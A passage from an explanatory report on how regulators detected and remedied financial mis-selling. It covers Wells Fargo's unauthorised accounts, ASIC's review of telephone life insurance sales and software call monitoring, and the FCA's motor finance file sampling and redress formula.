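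How accurate a list of suspect accounts must be depends on its use. Refunding too many customers cost little, because about 190,000 of the 3.5 million accounts had incurred fees and the refunds on them came to $6.1 million, or about $32 each. The bank began paying in February 2016 by crediting accounts and posting cheques, so these customers did not have to complain or prove anything, unlike most victims of British payment protection insurance. It would have been unfair to dismiss an employee because of the same list without further evidence, such as a call to the customer. The bank did later contact customers with inactive credit cards to ask whether they had authorised them. Asking a random sample of flagged customers would also have given a much better estimate of how many accounts were unauthorised.

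About 95% of the flagged accounts had cost the customer nothing in fees, and a customer might never learn that an unused account existed. This helps explain why staff, who could see what was happening in their own branch, raised the alarm much earlier and more clearly than customers did. Supervisors would not have that source of evidence if the seller were an AI agent. An unauthorised credit card could also damage a customer's credit score and make later borrowing more expensive. PwC's search did not measure that loss, and customers had to claim for it themselves under a $142 million class-action settlement.

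### Forty other banks

The OCC's reviewers recommended that when the agency finds a major problem at one bank, it consider whether to check others, according to a summary by the law firm Paul Weiss. The agency had already begun such a review in September 2016, covering sales practices at more than 40 large and mid-sized banks, which had opened at least 500 million accounts over three years.

Comptroller Joseph Otting told Congress in June 2018 that the review had found about 20,000 accounts with problems, fewer than half of which were potentially unauthorised (Los Angeles Times, 2018). Credit cards were the most frequent source, according to American Banker's *Credit cards draw regulators’ focus in review of unauthorized accounts*. Otting concluded that the problem was not systemic across the industry.

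PwC flagged one in 47 accounts at Wells Fargo, about a thousand times the OCC's rate of one in 50,000 at other banks (about 10,000 unauthorised accounts in 500 million). The gap is wide enough that Wells Fargo was probably worse than its competitors, but nobody can say by how much without running the same search on all of them. PwC included every account that it could not rule out, while the OCC seems to have counted accounts for which a bank could not show the customer's consent. If one in 500 of the other banks' accounts had matched PwC's patterns, a search like the one at Wells Fargo would have flagged a million of them.

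The review revealed more about causes, because the OCC also examined pay and sales quotas. Some banks gave staff credit for accounts that customers never fully activated, or that contained only money from another account at the same bank. Wells Fargo's goals had rewarded the same things. American Banker's *Wells Fargo not alone* adds that short-term sales promotions without proper controls were among the most common factors behind the problems. The OCC issued 252 orders to correct weaknesses. American Banker's *Banks took wide-ranging actions to head off more sales abuses* reports that some banks then began to reward teams instead of individuals, and some used mystery shoppers more.

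The OCC refused to name the banks where it had found unauthorised accounts, because the results of bank examinations are confidential. Democrats in Congress objected that customers could not tell whether their own bank was involved, and one called the secrecy a moral hazard. Confidentiality may make banks more open with examiners, although it did not make Wells Fargo's executives open in 2015. The OCC could have published a rate for each bank without naming any of them, which would have shown whether the 10,000 accounts were concentrated at a few banks or spread across many.

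## Life insurance sold by telephone in Australia: listening to calls and tracing what happened to the policies

Australian firms that sold life insurance by telephone recorded their calls, so a supervisor could find out what had happened to a policy and then listen to the sales call. In the Wells Fargo case, the account data could not show what branch staff had told customers.

Customers buy "direct" life insurance from an insurer or its sales partner, not through a pension fund or an adviser who considers their circumstances. In 2016 ASIC, Australia's conduct supervisor, found that insurers declined more claims on direct policies than on others. It then examined whether the way firms designed and sold the policies was to blame, and published the results in *The sale of direct life insurance* (2018).

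ASIC collected figures on lapses and claims from eight insurers. It listened to calls from five of them and from three distributors that sold on behalf of two others. The eighth insurer left the direct market early in the review. The first set of 151 calls, mostly from 2010 to 2016, contained only sales that had turned out badly, because ASIC asked every firm for the four most recent policies that had lapsed within three years of the sale and the four most recent declined claims for each of three products. The second set contained 393 calls from July and August 2017, just after a new industry code of practice took effect. ASIC chose some of these at random and others to cover products with high sales or risky features.

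### Cancellations, lapses and failed claims

Eighteen percent of the policies sold between 2012 and 2017 ended during the cooling-off period, a window of at least two weeks in which the buyer can cancel for free. Of the remaining policies, 27% lapsed within a year, meaning the customer cancelled or stopped paying, and 47% lapsed within three years. That leaves about 43 of every 100 policies sold still in force after three years, though ASIC's *Improving the sale of direct life insurance* gives the figure as 39.

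People generally buy life insurance to keep for many years. Someone who cancels within a fortnight probably regrets buying it and may have bought under pressure, while someone who drops the policy at the first price rise may never have heard that the price would go up.

Failed claims suggest that the customer kept the policy but misunderstood it. The insurer may be right to decline such a claim and the sale may still have been a bad one. If a family claims on an accident policy after a death from cancer, they evidently thought it covered illness. Outcomes varied widely between products:

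| Claims reported 2014–17 | Paid | Declined | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term life | 75% | 14% | 11% |
| Income protection (replaces lost earnings) | 54% | 14% | 32% |
| Total and permanent disability | 44% | 26% | 30% |
| Accidental death | 26% | 36% | 38% |

Accidental death insurance also paid out only 16 cents in claims for every dollar of premiums.

The firms had innocent explanations for these figures. Customers shop around, and in about 20% of the calls the buyer was replacing another policy. Some people buy insurance because they suspect they are ill and hide this from the insurer, which leads to declined claims. Some firms also logged every enquiry as a claim, and as a withdrawn claim if the caller took it no further.

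These explanations probably don't cover everything, because cancellation and lapse rates varied widely between firms. The share of policies cancelled in the cooling-off period ranged from 3% at one firm to 31% at another, and the share that lapsed within three years ranged from about 14% to 58%. But the firm with the lowest lapse rate sold only life policies that required customers to answer health questions before buying, and people willing to do that may have been more committed from the start.

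### Tracing a bad outcome back to the call

ASIC's reviewers compared each recording with the letters and documents about the lapse or claim to separate bad sales from innocent causes. In one case, a woman buying income protection did not understand what a "pre-existing condition" was, and the salesperson gave the example of a leg that was already broken. Twenty months later, doctors diagnosed a condition that caused chronic pain in her heels and feet. The insurer declined her claim because she had previously seen doctors about general aches and pains. The claims data would have looked the same if she had knowingly hidden the condition, but the recording showed that the salesperson's explanation had been far too narrow.

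The reviewers concluded that the sales call had probably contributed to 55 of the 88 lapses and 22 of the 63 declined claims. So in this sample, a lapse was a better sign of a bad sale than a declined claim, but neither was reliable for an individual customer.

These shares are less reliable than they look because the reviewers knew how each case had ended, which makes it easier to hear a cause in the call. The first set also contained no policies that customers had kept. Salespeople mentioned a gift or promotion in 31% of the calls that led to lapses, but without the figure for sales that lasted, we can't tell whether that is unusually high. A fairer test would have mixed calls from lapsed and kept policies and had reviewers grade them without knowing the outcome. ASIC also took similar numbers of calls from large and small firms, so the results are not rates for the whole market.

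In some cases the link between the sales call and the cancellation is still hard to dispute. One customer gave payment details just to get the policy documents, then called to cancel because they had never meant to buy.

### What salespeople were saying in 2017

The 2017 calls were better than the older ones, but ASIC heard pressure selling at four of the eight firms. One firm pressured customers in 30% of its calls by offering to delay the first payment. In one call from the review, a woman who had just woken after a night shift asked for documents to read later. The salesperson agreed but kept talking and took her payment details, saying the first payment could wait. Six months later she noticed money leaving her account and said she had not bought anything.

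In older calls, salespeople had often urged hesitant customers to buy now and cancel during the cooling-off period. By 2017 firms were getting the same result with delayed payments. The Indian insurance agents had similarly switched products when a disclosure rule covered one high-commission product but not another.

Six firms "downgraded" customers, offering them a more limited policy after turning them down for the one they wanted. One customer could not get term life insurance because of a brain tumour. The salesperson offered a policy that paid only for accidents and described it as "the same as a life cover". At another firm, salespeople congratulated rejected customers on qualifying for the lesser product.

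The salespeople's most common fault was leaving out information. Many policies had premiums that rose as the customer aged, and in 58% of those sales the salesperson did not mention this unless the customer asked. Customers seldom realised what they had missed. In a survey of recent buyers, four in five were fairly or very confident that they had the right policy, yet 66% did not know what it excluded.

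### Bonuses, cold calls and the sixteenth sale

ASIC also compared pay schemes. At one firm, a salesperson who made 15 sales in a month received no commission, and one who made 16 received almost 1,000 Australian dollars. Four firms had what ASIC calls a retrospective accelerator, which raises the commission on every sale already made in the period once the seller passes a target. In one such scheme, one extra sale could raise a month's bonus from about $9,000 to more than $15,000. None of the four firms specifically checked the call that took a seller past the target.

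ASIC heard pressure selling at four of the five firms whose pay schemes it considered high-risk, and at none of the three with safer schemes. This fits the idea that pay drives conduct, but eight firms is a small sample, and the four that pressured customers were also the four that still relied on outbound calls, in which the firm rings someone who has not asked to discuss insurance.

One firm was an exception. It had some of the riskiest bonuses in the review, yet ASIC heard no pressure selling in its calls, and its lapse rates were well below average. It sold only to people who had contacted it, and it paid a relatively high basic salary. People who ring an insurer usually want insurance, so salespeople have less need to pressure them. Cold calling therefore predicted pressure selling in 2017 slightly better than pay did, although cold calling and risky bonuses together were probably worse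 than either alone.

### Firms that listened and heard nothing wrong

All these firms had staff who listened to calls and scored them. ASIC obtained 71 of their assessments of calls it had also reviewed. It had found problems in 29 of these calls, and the firms' checkers had missed its main concerns in 26 of them. The firms had identified pressure selling in one of the 18 calls in which ASIC heard it.

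The checkers were mostly independent of the sales teams and got no bonus for passing a bad call. They missed the problems largely because of what their firms had told them to look for. One firm automatically failed any call that involved pressure selling, but it had never properly defined the term, and its checkers did not count delayed payments as pressure selling. Five firms also scored salespeople on how well they had tried to close the sale, including whether they had argued with enough of the customer's objections.

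Firms also listened to the wrong calls. Several concentrated on policies with health questions, because a wrongly recorded answer could cost the insurer money. They checked fewer sales of policies without health questions, where the customer bears the risk that a broad exclusion will apply. The share of calls checked ranged from 4% for one product to 89% for another, and the only firm that checked every call had made fewer than ten sales that month.

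The *Final Report* (2019) of the Financial Services Royal Commission, a public inquiry into Australian finance, includes evidence from ClearView, one of the reviewed insurers. ClearView had given ASIC 42 calls with problems that its own witness, Gregory Martin, described as "almost endemic" in its direct sales. Its checkers had previously reviewed only ten of the 42 and failed just a few. ClearView's lawyers listened to the same calls and disagreed with the checkers about how many were problematic.

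### Freedom Insurance, where customers struggled to cancel

The inquiry also examined Freedom Insurance, a telephone seller that was not in ASIC's review. In June 2016, a Freedom salesperson rang a man with Down syndrome whose only income was a disability pension. The salesperson asked whether his mother was at home and ended the call after learning that she was not. The same salesperson rang again two days later and sold him funeral, accidental death and accidental injury cover in eighteen and a half minutes. His father, Bruce Stewart, found out about the sale from a letter.

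Freedom argued that this was an isolated incident, but it had admitted treating at least six other vulnerable customers badly. The salesperson had received a written warning that January and a final one in February, while a supervisor kept encouraging him to "aim big". Under Freedom's marking rules at the time, a call could contain many false or misleading statements without failing.

Stewart's first attempt to cancel the policy failed. On the second, he and his son reached a team whose main job was to talk customers out of leaving. The Financial Services Royal Commission heard that Freedom received an average of 72 cancellation requests a day over twelve months, and that customers managed to cancel in only 28.5% of their calls. Some of the others may have changed their minds, but Freedom's chief operating officer conceded that the company had at times made it too hard to cancel.

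The cancellation rate alone is not a reliable way to detect mis-selling, because a firm can lower it either by selling more carefully or by obstructing customers who want to leave. Supervisors need to count requests to cancel as well as completed cancellations, and to listen to some of the calls in which the customer gave up trying to cancel.

### A ban on cold calls, and refunds

From January 2018, the law limited commission on life insurance. Firms that still paid it generally had to stay under a cap and recover money from the seller if the policy lapsed within two years. The Financial Services Royal Commission then recommended banning unsolicited insurance sales. ASIC (2019) banned cold-call sales of direct life insurance and consumer credit insurance from 13 January 2020. The ban exempted sellers who had given the customer personal advice, according to Bright Law's *ASIC bans unsolicited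 telephone sales of direct life insurance and CCI*.

The ban was more practical than better monitoring because a supervisor can establish who called whom much more easily than whether a salesperson applied too much pressure. Martin told the inquiry that it was difficult to see how an insurer could sell life insurance through outbound calls both profitably and legally. If he was right, customers lost little from the ban. Freedom had recently closed when ASIC proposed the ban in July 2019 (Taylor, 2019, *ASIC proposes ban on direct telephone life sales*).

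CommInsure, Commonwealth Bank's insurance business, was fined $700,000 for 87 breaches of the existing rules on unsolicited sales and was to refund more than $12 million to customers, according to SBS's *ASIC bans cold call life insurance sales*. ASIC's 2018 review reported that ClearView had begun refunding about $1.5 million to 16,000 people, but the Financial Services Royal Commission described full or partial refunds for about 8,200 customers and said another 16,000 or so were only offered a review of their sales call.

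ClearView could make such an offer because it could listen to recordings of its sales calls. Reviewers of British pension transfers often had to guess what an adviser had said from an incomplete paper file. But the 16,000 ClearView customers had to reply to the offer before anyone would listen to their calls, and those who had misunderstood their policies had little reason to reply.

### Software that listens to every call

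Reviewing these calls had taken several ASIC employees many months. In 2019 ASIC tested whether software could do the same work, iTnews reported in *ASIC plan for AI snoops on insurance calls strains hearing*. The trial used 1,710 calls from ten insurers, according to *Approach to Market (ATM)* (2019), a presentation by Call Journey, a software company that took part. Poor sound quality on many recordings limited the results.

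*ASIC Regtech Voice Analytics & Voice to Text Findings* (Buettner, 2019) sorted misconduct by how hard it was for software to detect. Software could look for a missing warning or an unexplained exclusion with word searches and simple rules. It needed more complex logic to detect downgrading or the use of the cooling-off period to close a sale. The hardest task was recognising that a customer was vulnerable, did not understand or was agreeing to everything, which required analysis of the voice as well as the words. The sale to Stewart's son belongs in this group. Buettner concluded that the technology could not yet replace people.

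Software that makes many mistakes can still improve on how these firms checked their calls. Suppose a firm makes 10,000 sales calls and 500 involve pressure. If staff listen to a random 1,000 calls, they hear about 50 pressure sales. If they recognise one in 18, as in ASIC's comparison, they find about three. If software instead screens all 10,000 calls, catches a third of the pressure sales and wrongly flags 4% of the other calls, staff have only about 550 calls to listen to, and about 167 of them involve pressure.

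But if the same staff judge the flagged calls by the same marking rules, they will dismiss most of the 167. A firm that does not regard delayed payments as pressure can check every call and still miss the practice. A language model may do better on the moderately difficult cases because it can interpret a whole conversation instead of searching for phrases, but it will still miss whatever its instructions leave out. Calls that independent people have graded, such as ASIC's 393, would make a good test, provided the firm counts both the bad calls missed and the honest ones flagged.

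Insurers adopted the technology anyway. MLC Life Insurance planned in 2019 to check all its sales calls automatically, according to iTnews' *MLC Life Insurance starts deploying voice analytics*, and TAL told Riskinfo that it was running software on all of its sales calls. Both are the companies' accounts of their own systems. In August 2025, ASIC sent insurers a letter, *Improving the direct sale of life insurance*, based on documents from July 2021 to June 2024. ASIC found that several firms were by then using AI to check every sales call, but that some had adopted a "set and forget" approach or tested their systems too little. The letter contains no error rates, so it is evidence that firms were checking more calls, but not that they were catching more bad sales. Most firms checked a smaller share of the calls in which customers tried to cancel than of sales calls, despite what had happened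 at Freedom.

Since the 2018 review, the lapse rate for directly sold death cover has fallen from 14.1% to 12.1%, and fewer customers have withdrawn claims. But the rate of claim disputes has more than doubled, which could reflect poor sales, harsher decisions on claims or customers being more willing to object. The software alone cannot explain the fall in lapses, because the limits on commission and the ban on cold calls also came into force between the two reviews.

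## British motor finance: price data, test visits and a random sample of 4,041 files

British car loans harmed customers mainly through the interest rate. Customers wanted to borrow and did, but neither a recording of the sale nor the signed agreement would have shown that they could have paid less. The FCA found the overcharging by comparing thousands of loans.

A car dealer who arranges finance acts as a credit broker, introducing the customer to a lender in return for commission. Under a discretionary commission arrangement, the lender let the dealer choose the interest rate, within limits, and paid more commission when the dealer chose a higher one.

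Suppose a lender will accept an annual percentage rate (APR) of 6% on a £10,000 loan over four years. At that rate, the customer pays about £1,240 in interest. If the dealer sets the rate at 10%, the interest rises to about £2,075. A dealer who receives half of the extra £835 earns almost £420 for raising the rate.

The FCA's *Diagnostic report* (2026), which sets out the evidence for its later redress scheme, calls this type of contract an "increasing difference in charges". In a "reducing" contract, the lender set a maximum rate and the dealer lost commission by going below it. Under scaled commission, the commission varied with the interest rate within narrower limits. A flat fee was the same at any interest rate, so the dealer gained nothing by charging more.

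### Comparing what customers paid

The FCA took over regulation of motor finance in 2014 and announced a review in April 2017. It first examined contracts between large lenders and their main dealers. The contracts showed the incentive, but not whether dealers acted on it or whether lenders' controls restrained them.

The FCA then collected loan data from 20 lenders with about 60% of the market. Each supplied a tenth of its 2017 agreements, up to 1,000. The dataset held 15,672 loans, according to the FCA's *Motor Finance Consumer Redress Scheme Technical Annex 1* (2026).

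Lenders charge riskier borrowers more, so the FCA's economists adjusted for credit score, income, age, loan size and length, dealer type and other factors when comparing rates. The FCA's *Our work on motor finance* (2019) reports that under reducing contracts, a 1% rise in the dealer's earnings was associated with a 1.3% rise in the customer's interest costs. There was no such link under flat fees.

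On a typical £10,000 loan over four years under a reducing contract, customers paid about £1,100 (50%) more interest when the dealer's commission was high (the 75th percentile) than when it was low (the 25th). This difference is not the average overcharge. To estimate the total cost, the FCA compared all the discretionary contracts with flat-fee ones. It put the cost at £300 million a year, or about £540 for each of the 560,000 customers affected. The estimate covers only the 20 lenders.

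Differences in credit score accounted for about 69% of the variation in interest rates under flat fees but almost none of it under reducing contracts, where a good credit record did little to get a borrower a better rate.

The FCA found that difference-in-charges contracts were most common among borrowers with middling credit scores, and that commission followed credit scores more closely under flat fees. Both findings count against the innocent explanation that dealers were paid more because riskier borrowers can take more work. Lenders did not assign contracts to dealers at random, however, so some unmeasured difference between dealers could explain part of the estimated gap. Some dealers may also have used part of their commission to cut the price of the car, which a comparison of interest rates would miss. Neither possibility easily explains why commission followed credit scores less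 closely under difference-in-charges contracts.

### Visits to 122 brokers

The loan data could be used to estimate the cost of the problem, but not to find out what customers knew. The FCA sent mystery shoppers to 122 dealers and online brokers, and only 11 mentioned during the visit that they might receive commission. These were one of 37 franchised dealers, four of 60 independent dealers, two of 14 car supermarkets and four of 11 online brokers.

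The testers stopped before agreeing a loan, so some dealers might have disclosed the commission in the final paperwork. The FCA doubted that this would be early enough to alert customers to the conflict of interest or the possibility of negotiating the rate. The sample was also small and contained too many independent dealers to represent the market.

Testers also heard sales talk that would not show up in loan data. Some salespeople promoted a personal contract purchase, which has low monthly payments and a large final payment to keep the car, even when the tester had clearly said they wanted to own the car outright. But the testers never took out loans, so their visits could not show how much real customers were overpaying.

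A survey of the 20 lenders helped explain why nobody had stopped the practice. Some lenders thought they only had to check that the FCA had authorised a dealer, because the FCA would then monitor the dealer's compliance. But the FCA expected lenders to take reasonable steps to monitor dealers acting for them. Until 2019, sales staff at the largest lenders typically oversaw the dealers they also had to win business from.

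### A ban, and then the courts

The FCA banned discretionary commission from 28 January 2021, 22 months after publishing its findings. All but two of the lenders in its later file review kept a discretionary model until the ban. If the cost had stayed at £300 million a year, customers of the 20 lenders would have paid about £550 million extra over those 22 months, though the pandemic may have reduced sales.

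After the ban, average flat-fee commission in the FCA's data rose from £233 to £706, and the average APR on flat-fee loans rose from 8.6% to 9.2%. The mix of flat-fee loans had changed, because dealers now received a flat fee for loans that would previously have earned them discretionary commission. Discretionary loans had been more expensive before the ban, with an average commission of £876 and an average APR of 9.9%, so the increases do not mean that the ban failed.

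The ban did not help people who had already borrowed. In January 2024 the ombudsman published decisions upholding complaints about discretionary commission, and early that year the FCA appointed a skilled person to examine loans going back to April 2007. The Court of Appeal's ruling for three borrowers in October 2024 exposed lenders to claims about other kinds of commission, so the FCA extended its work to those too.

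The Supreme Court ruled on the same cases on 1 August 2025, and the FCA then consulted on a redress scheme, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *motor finance compensation scheme to include implementation period* (2026). The court overturned much of the earlier ruling but found for one borrower, Johnson. Johnson's paperwork referred to a panel of lenders, although the dealer's contract tied the dealer to one of them.

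### How the FCA chose the files

In motor finance, unlike in the hedging pilot, the files for each lender came from a random draw. The 4,041 files belong to four samples:

| Type of commission | Lenders | Files | Margin of error for a 50% finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discretionary, main review | 11, chosen for risk | 3,263 | About 6 points for each lender |
| Discretionary, rest of the market | 12, drawn at random by size group | 70 | About 14 points |
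| Other commission, for comparison | The same 11 | 109 | Not designed to give a rate |
| Other commission, whole market | 36, including the largest | 599 | About 5 points |

The 11 lenders in the main review had about 66% of the market by loan value. The FCA chose them partly for their size and the number of complaints the ombudsman had received about them. The skilled person randomly selected 299 discretionary loans from each lender, spread across years and types of commission, plus 299 spares to replace files that were missing or outside the review's scope. A few lenders ended up with slightly fewer than 299 loans in the sample.

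Reviewers then completed a form with 107 items for each loan. These included the amount borrowed, the APR, the commission, whether the dealer had used its discretion and any disclosure of commission in the customer's documents. The reviewers noted the source of each answer, such as a signed agreement or a screenshot of the lender's system. They recorded only facts, and the FCA decided whether these amounted to a breach of its rules or the law.

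FCA staff rechecked 231 of the skilled person's discretionary files while the review was under way, so they could correct any misunderstanding before it affected every file. For example, they noticed that some lenders set their limits as APRs while the form asked only about other measures of interest, so they added questions about APRs. Lenders saw about a tenth of the completed files and could dispute the answers. Lenders also had to attest that they had taken all reasonable steps to supply complete records.

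The 599 files on other types of commission went through a weaker process, because the lenders completed the forms themselves. The FCA fully checked about two files per lender and looked at the disclosure documents for all 599.

### What 299 files can establish

The FCA found no evidence in any of the 3,333 discretionary files that anyone had told the customer about the discretionary arrangement, or that the customer knew the amount of commission. About 60% contained some disclosure, usually that the dealer "may" receive commission. One broker's document included the sentence "Lenders may pay us a fee for these introductions". Customers could not tell from this sentence that the broker could raise their interest rate to increase the fee.

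The usual 95% margin of error for a percentage from a random sample of n files is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of sampled files with a given feature. If half of a lender's 299 sampled files have the feature, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.25/299), or 5.7 percentage points, so the true share for that lender is probably between 44% and 56%.

If a reviewer checks 299 randomly chosen files from a lender and finds no proper disclosure, the true rate is probably below 1%. If the rate were 1%, each file would have a 0.99 chance of lacking a disclosure, and the chance that all 299 lacked one would be 0.99 to the power 299, or about 0.05.

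The FCA seems to have confused these two calculations. The main text of both the FCA's *Diagnostic report* (2025) and the March 2026 edition gives the sample's margin of error as plus or minus 1%. In an annex to both, the FCA's independent statistician, Susan Purdon, puts it at about 6 points. Her figure is right for a finding near 50%, where a 1-point margin would require about 9,600 files per lender. The 1% probably comes from the calculation for a finding of zero, because 299 is the smallest sample for which 0.99 to the power n falls below 0.05. The main finding still holds, but the 60% figure is less precise than the FCA suggests.

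The 60% may also differ from the share across the whole market, because the skilled person took about the same number of files from every large lender and the FCA reports simple shares of all files. Suppose one lender made a million loans and disclosed commission in 80% of them, while another made 100,000 and disclosed it in 40%. Equal samples would give an average of 60%, but about 76% of customers would have received a disclosure. An analyst would have to give the bigger lender more weight to get the market-wide figure, though weighting makes no difference to a finding of zero at every lender.

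### When the disclosure document is missing

Lenders typically delete records six years after a loan ends, and some dealers had closed, so many of the older files had gaps. If the reviewers found no disclosure document, they generally answered "no" when asked whether there was evidence that the customer had been told. They found no sign of any commission disclosure in 1,338 files, or 40%. Those customers may still have been told, so the share who received some disclosure could be anywhere from 60% to 100%.

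The 60% of files with evidence of disclosure includes 375 where the only evidence was a standard document that the lender said it had used at the time, with nothing linking it to the customer. The skilled person marked these files inconclusive, but the FCA counted them as disclosures, which favoured lenders. Without them, the share falls to 48%.

Missing records also distort the trend. Only three of 86 files from 2007 showed that the customer had been told commission might be paid, compared with 296 of 326 from 2018. Some of this improvement was probably real, since lenders began issuing guidance to dealers in about 2012, but some may only reflect better-preserved records. Replacing a missing file with another random one maintains the sample size but does not remove this bias, because loans with surviving records may differ from those without.

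The finding of zero is more robust. Nearly 2,000 files contained a disclosure about commission, and none of these disclosures mentioned the discretionary arrangement. If only 180 of a lender's 299 files have usable documents, the upper limit on the true disclosure rate rises from 1% to about 1.7%, assuming the lost documents resembled the surviving ones. Few dealers are likely to have explained the arrangement aloud without recording it, because the mystery shoppers had found that few mentioned commission at all.

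Missing documents made undisclosed ties between dealers and lenders look less common. Some dealers had to offer each customer to one lender first, an arrangement known as a right of first refusal. The FCA re-read 570 discretionary files and found this arrangement in 164 of them. The dealer had disclosed it in 16 of those files and had not in 77, and the documents were missing in the other 71. The FCA counted only the 77 and reported undisclosed ties in 13.5% of the 570 files. If the rate of non-disclosure was the same in the 71 incomplete files as in the 93 complete ones, the figure would be about 24%.

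In the March 2026 edition, the FCA left the file results unchanged but updated the separate loan data after five lenders sent revised figures. The revisions raised the number of agreements from 31.85 million to 32.82 million and the average non-discretionary commission from £494 to £544. The new summary also gives 32 undisclosed ties in 295 non-discretionary files, where the FCA originally reported 28. The 32 appears to be a slip, because both editions give the share as 9.5%, which matches 28, and 32 was the number of disclosed ties.

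### A standard formula for the loss

The file review could show that lenders had failed to disclose commission, but not how much this had cost each borrower. The minimum APR the dealer could have charged was missing from 1,803 of the 3,333 files. The FCA therefore went back to price data and created a standard formula for the redress scheme it established on 30 March 2026.

It estimated that in 2017–2021, APRs on non-discretionary loans were on average 17% lower than on comparable discretionary loans, for example 8.3% rather than 10%. For most customers, compensation is the average of the commission the dealer received and the loss calculated from this difference, plus interest.

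If the dealer earned £700 in commission on the earlier example of a £10,000 loan at 10%, the lender would pay the customer the average of that commission and the customer's loss. At 8.3%, the customer would have paid about £1,720 in interest over the four years instead of £2,075, a loss of about £357. The average is roughly £530, and the lender adds simple interest of at least 3% a year. A cap reduces the payment in about a third of cases. One cap is 90% of the commission, plus interest. Here that would be £630 before interest, so it would not apply. About 90,000 customers whose cases closely resemble Johnson's get back all of the commission.

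The FCA had much less data on loans made before April 2014, so it used a 21% reduction for those, about halfway between 17% and the 26% that would on average repay the whole commission. The gap between average APRs on discretionary and other loans was 5.3 percentage points before April 2014 and 1.4 points afterwards, which gives some support for a higher figure for older loans. But the FCA chose 21% by judgement rather than measuring it. The FCA says using 21% adds an average of £31 to compensation for these loans.

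In the interest-rate hedge cases, banks had to decide what each customer would have bought instead, which caused a lot of trouble. A standard formula avoids that question but creates some unfairness between customers. If two customers both paid 10%, the formula uses 8.3% as the rate both should have paid, even if one dealer had added four percentage points and the other only half a point. Including commission in the formula corrects for some of this, because a dealer who raised the rate further usually earned more.

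### Disputes over the estimate

Lenders and trade bodies objected that the FCA had not shown that secrecy about commission caused any loss. Their own research suggested that customers care mainly about the monthly payment and shop around regardless of what they know about commission.

The FCA had tried to test this by comparing customers who had been told about discretionary commission with those who had not, but the file review had found nobody who had been told. In the 599 non-discretionary files, any disclosure of commission was associated with an APR 3.4 percentage points lower. But the sample was small and had no direct measure of borrowers' credit risk. The FCA accepted that the result was only indicative and did not use it to design the scheme.

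The lenders are therefore right that the 17% measures the difference between types of commission contract, not the effect of telling customers about them. Some customers would have signed anyway. But lenders disclosed so little that nobody can measure what proper disclosure would have achieved, and it would be odd if that allowed them to avoid paying. Only 26 of the 3,333 files contained evidence that the customer had negotiated the interest rate, and customers who do not know that a dealer can lower the rate have little reason to ask.

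Lenders, trade bodies and consumer groups also criticised the data, variously complaining that the original dataset covered only 18 lenders, that its period of 2019–2021 included the pandemic, and that it contained errors such as negative APRs. The FCA added another large lender and loans from 2017 and 2018, and revised how it cleaned the data. The new estimate was 17% for 2017–2021 but 13% for 2019–2021. At 13%, the loss in the example above falls from £357 to about £273. The pandemic takes up less of the longer period, which is a good reason to prefer it, but the difference shows how much the estimate depends on the years chosen. The scheme uses data from 2017–2021 to estimate losses on loans made over more than 17 years.

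By September 2026, lenders were accusing the FCA of "working backwards" to justify the scheme (Norman, 2026, *FCA 'worked backwards' to justify car finance redress, say lenders*). The FCA had been far more open about this scheme than its predecessor was about the hedging agreement. During the consultation, 29 people from 11 firms used its data room, where they could examine anonymised loans and rerun much of the analysis. But the tribunal hearing the legal challenges later required the FCA to disclose more about its calculations, according to Law360's *FCA Motor Finance Scheme Dispute Delayed To February 2027*.

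In November the FCA announced that it had miscategorised some of the loans used to calculate the 17% figure. Business Quarter's *FCA identifies motor finance calculation errors* (2026) reports that the FCA found the mistake while preparing its response to the challenges. *FCA admits motor finance categorisation errors* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the FCA's early work suggests a correction would change the figure by less than one percentage point in either direction and average compensation by less than £10. Even £10 on every agreement the FCA expects lenders to compensate would come to about £90 million, or little more than 1% of the total. The mistake matters more as evidence that outsiders need to be able to check a formula that applies to millions of people.

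### Paying people who have not complained

The scheme covers loans made between 6 April 2007 and 1 November 2024. A customer may qualify if nobody disclosed a discretionary arrangement, a tie to one lender or a high commission. A commission counts as high if it was at least 39% of the total cost of credit and 10% of the loan. Exceptions include loans with no interest or very small commissions. The FCA estimates that 12.1 million agreements are eligible, with average compensation of £829. It expects customers to take part for 75% of these agreements, which would bring total compensation to about £7.5 billion. If everyone took part, the total would be £10 billion.

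Lenders must search their own records and write to anyone who may be owed money, whereas payment protection insurance customers had to complain first. Recipients then have six months to reply. The letters should reach many people who never suspected a problem, but those who ignore them get nothing, and the FCA's estimates imply that about £2.5 billion will go unclaimed for this reason.

Lenders do not have to write to most of the customers they decide are owed nothing, unless those customers have complained. This helped to cut the cost of running the scheme to an estimated £1.6 billion, or 21p for every pound of compensation, compared with 42p in the hedging review. But customers who are wrongly excluded may never find out. They can still complain to the lender until 31 August 2027, and a customer who is told their loan was fair can ask the ombudsman to check whether the lender followed the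 rules. The FCA says it will closely supervise how lenders apply the exclusions. It could check their decisions by randomly sampling excluded loans from each lender, since it used random sampling to establish the original failings.

### Suspended until the tribunal decides

Three lenders have challenged the scheme: Volkswagen Financial Services, Mercedes-Benz Financial Services and Crédit Agricole's car finance business. Consumer Voice, a group represented by the law firm Courmacs Legal, has challenged it separately. The FCA asked the tribunal to strike out Consumer Voice's challenge, alleging that the group and Courmacs had not been frank about their commercial motives (Holloway, 2026, *FCA Motor Finance Challenge*). Those motives may affect whether Consumer Voice can bring the case, but they don't affect whether the formula is fair to customers.

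On 2 July 2026 the Upper Tribunal suspended parts of the scheme, on terms the FCA had agreed with all four challengers. Lenders do not have to calculate or pay compensation until the case ends (Wraight, 2026, *Tribunal extends motor finance challenge hearing to 3 March with redress suspended*). They must still identify the loans concerned, gather data on commission and tell some complainants that they are owed nothing. Barclays had been making its own settlement offers, but the FCA asked it to pause them after discovering the error in its data.

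The tribunal has set the hearing for 16 February to 3 March 2027, although *FCA in dock after admitting errors in motor finance redress scheme* (Rose, 2026) reports that the error could delay it. If the tribunal upholds the scheme and nobody appeals, the FCA expects payments to begin in 2027, eight years after it published its estimate of £300 million a year. If the tribunal strikes the scheme down, customers may have to rely on individual complaints. The ombudsman is already planning for a large increase in cases.

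## Charles Schwab's automated adviser: a conflict built into the system's design

According to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises American investment advisers, the brokerage Charles Schwab's financial interest shaped the portfolios that its software gave to customers, so the same conflict affected everyone who used the service. No Schwab salesperson made a decision like that of the British car dealers, who each chose how far to raise a customer's interest rate.

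The service was a robo-adviser, software that assigns customers to investment portfolios by fixed rules. Customers state their goals, how long they plan to invest and how much risk they can accept, and those who give the same answers get the same portfolio. The software then rebalances each portfolio automatically. For example, if shares rise until they make up too much of the portfolio, it sells some and buys more of the other assets.

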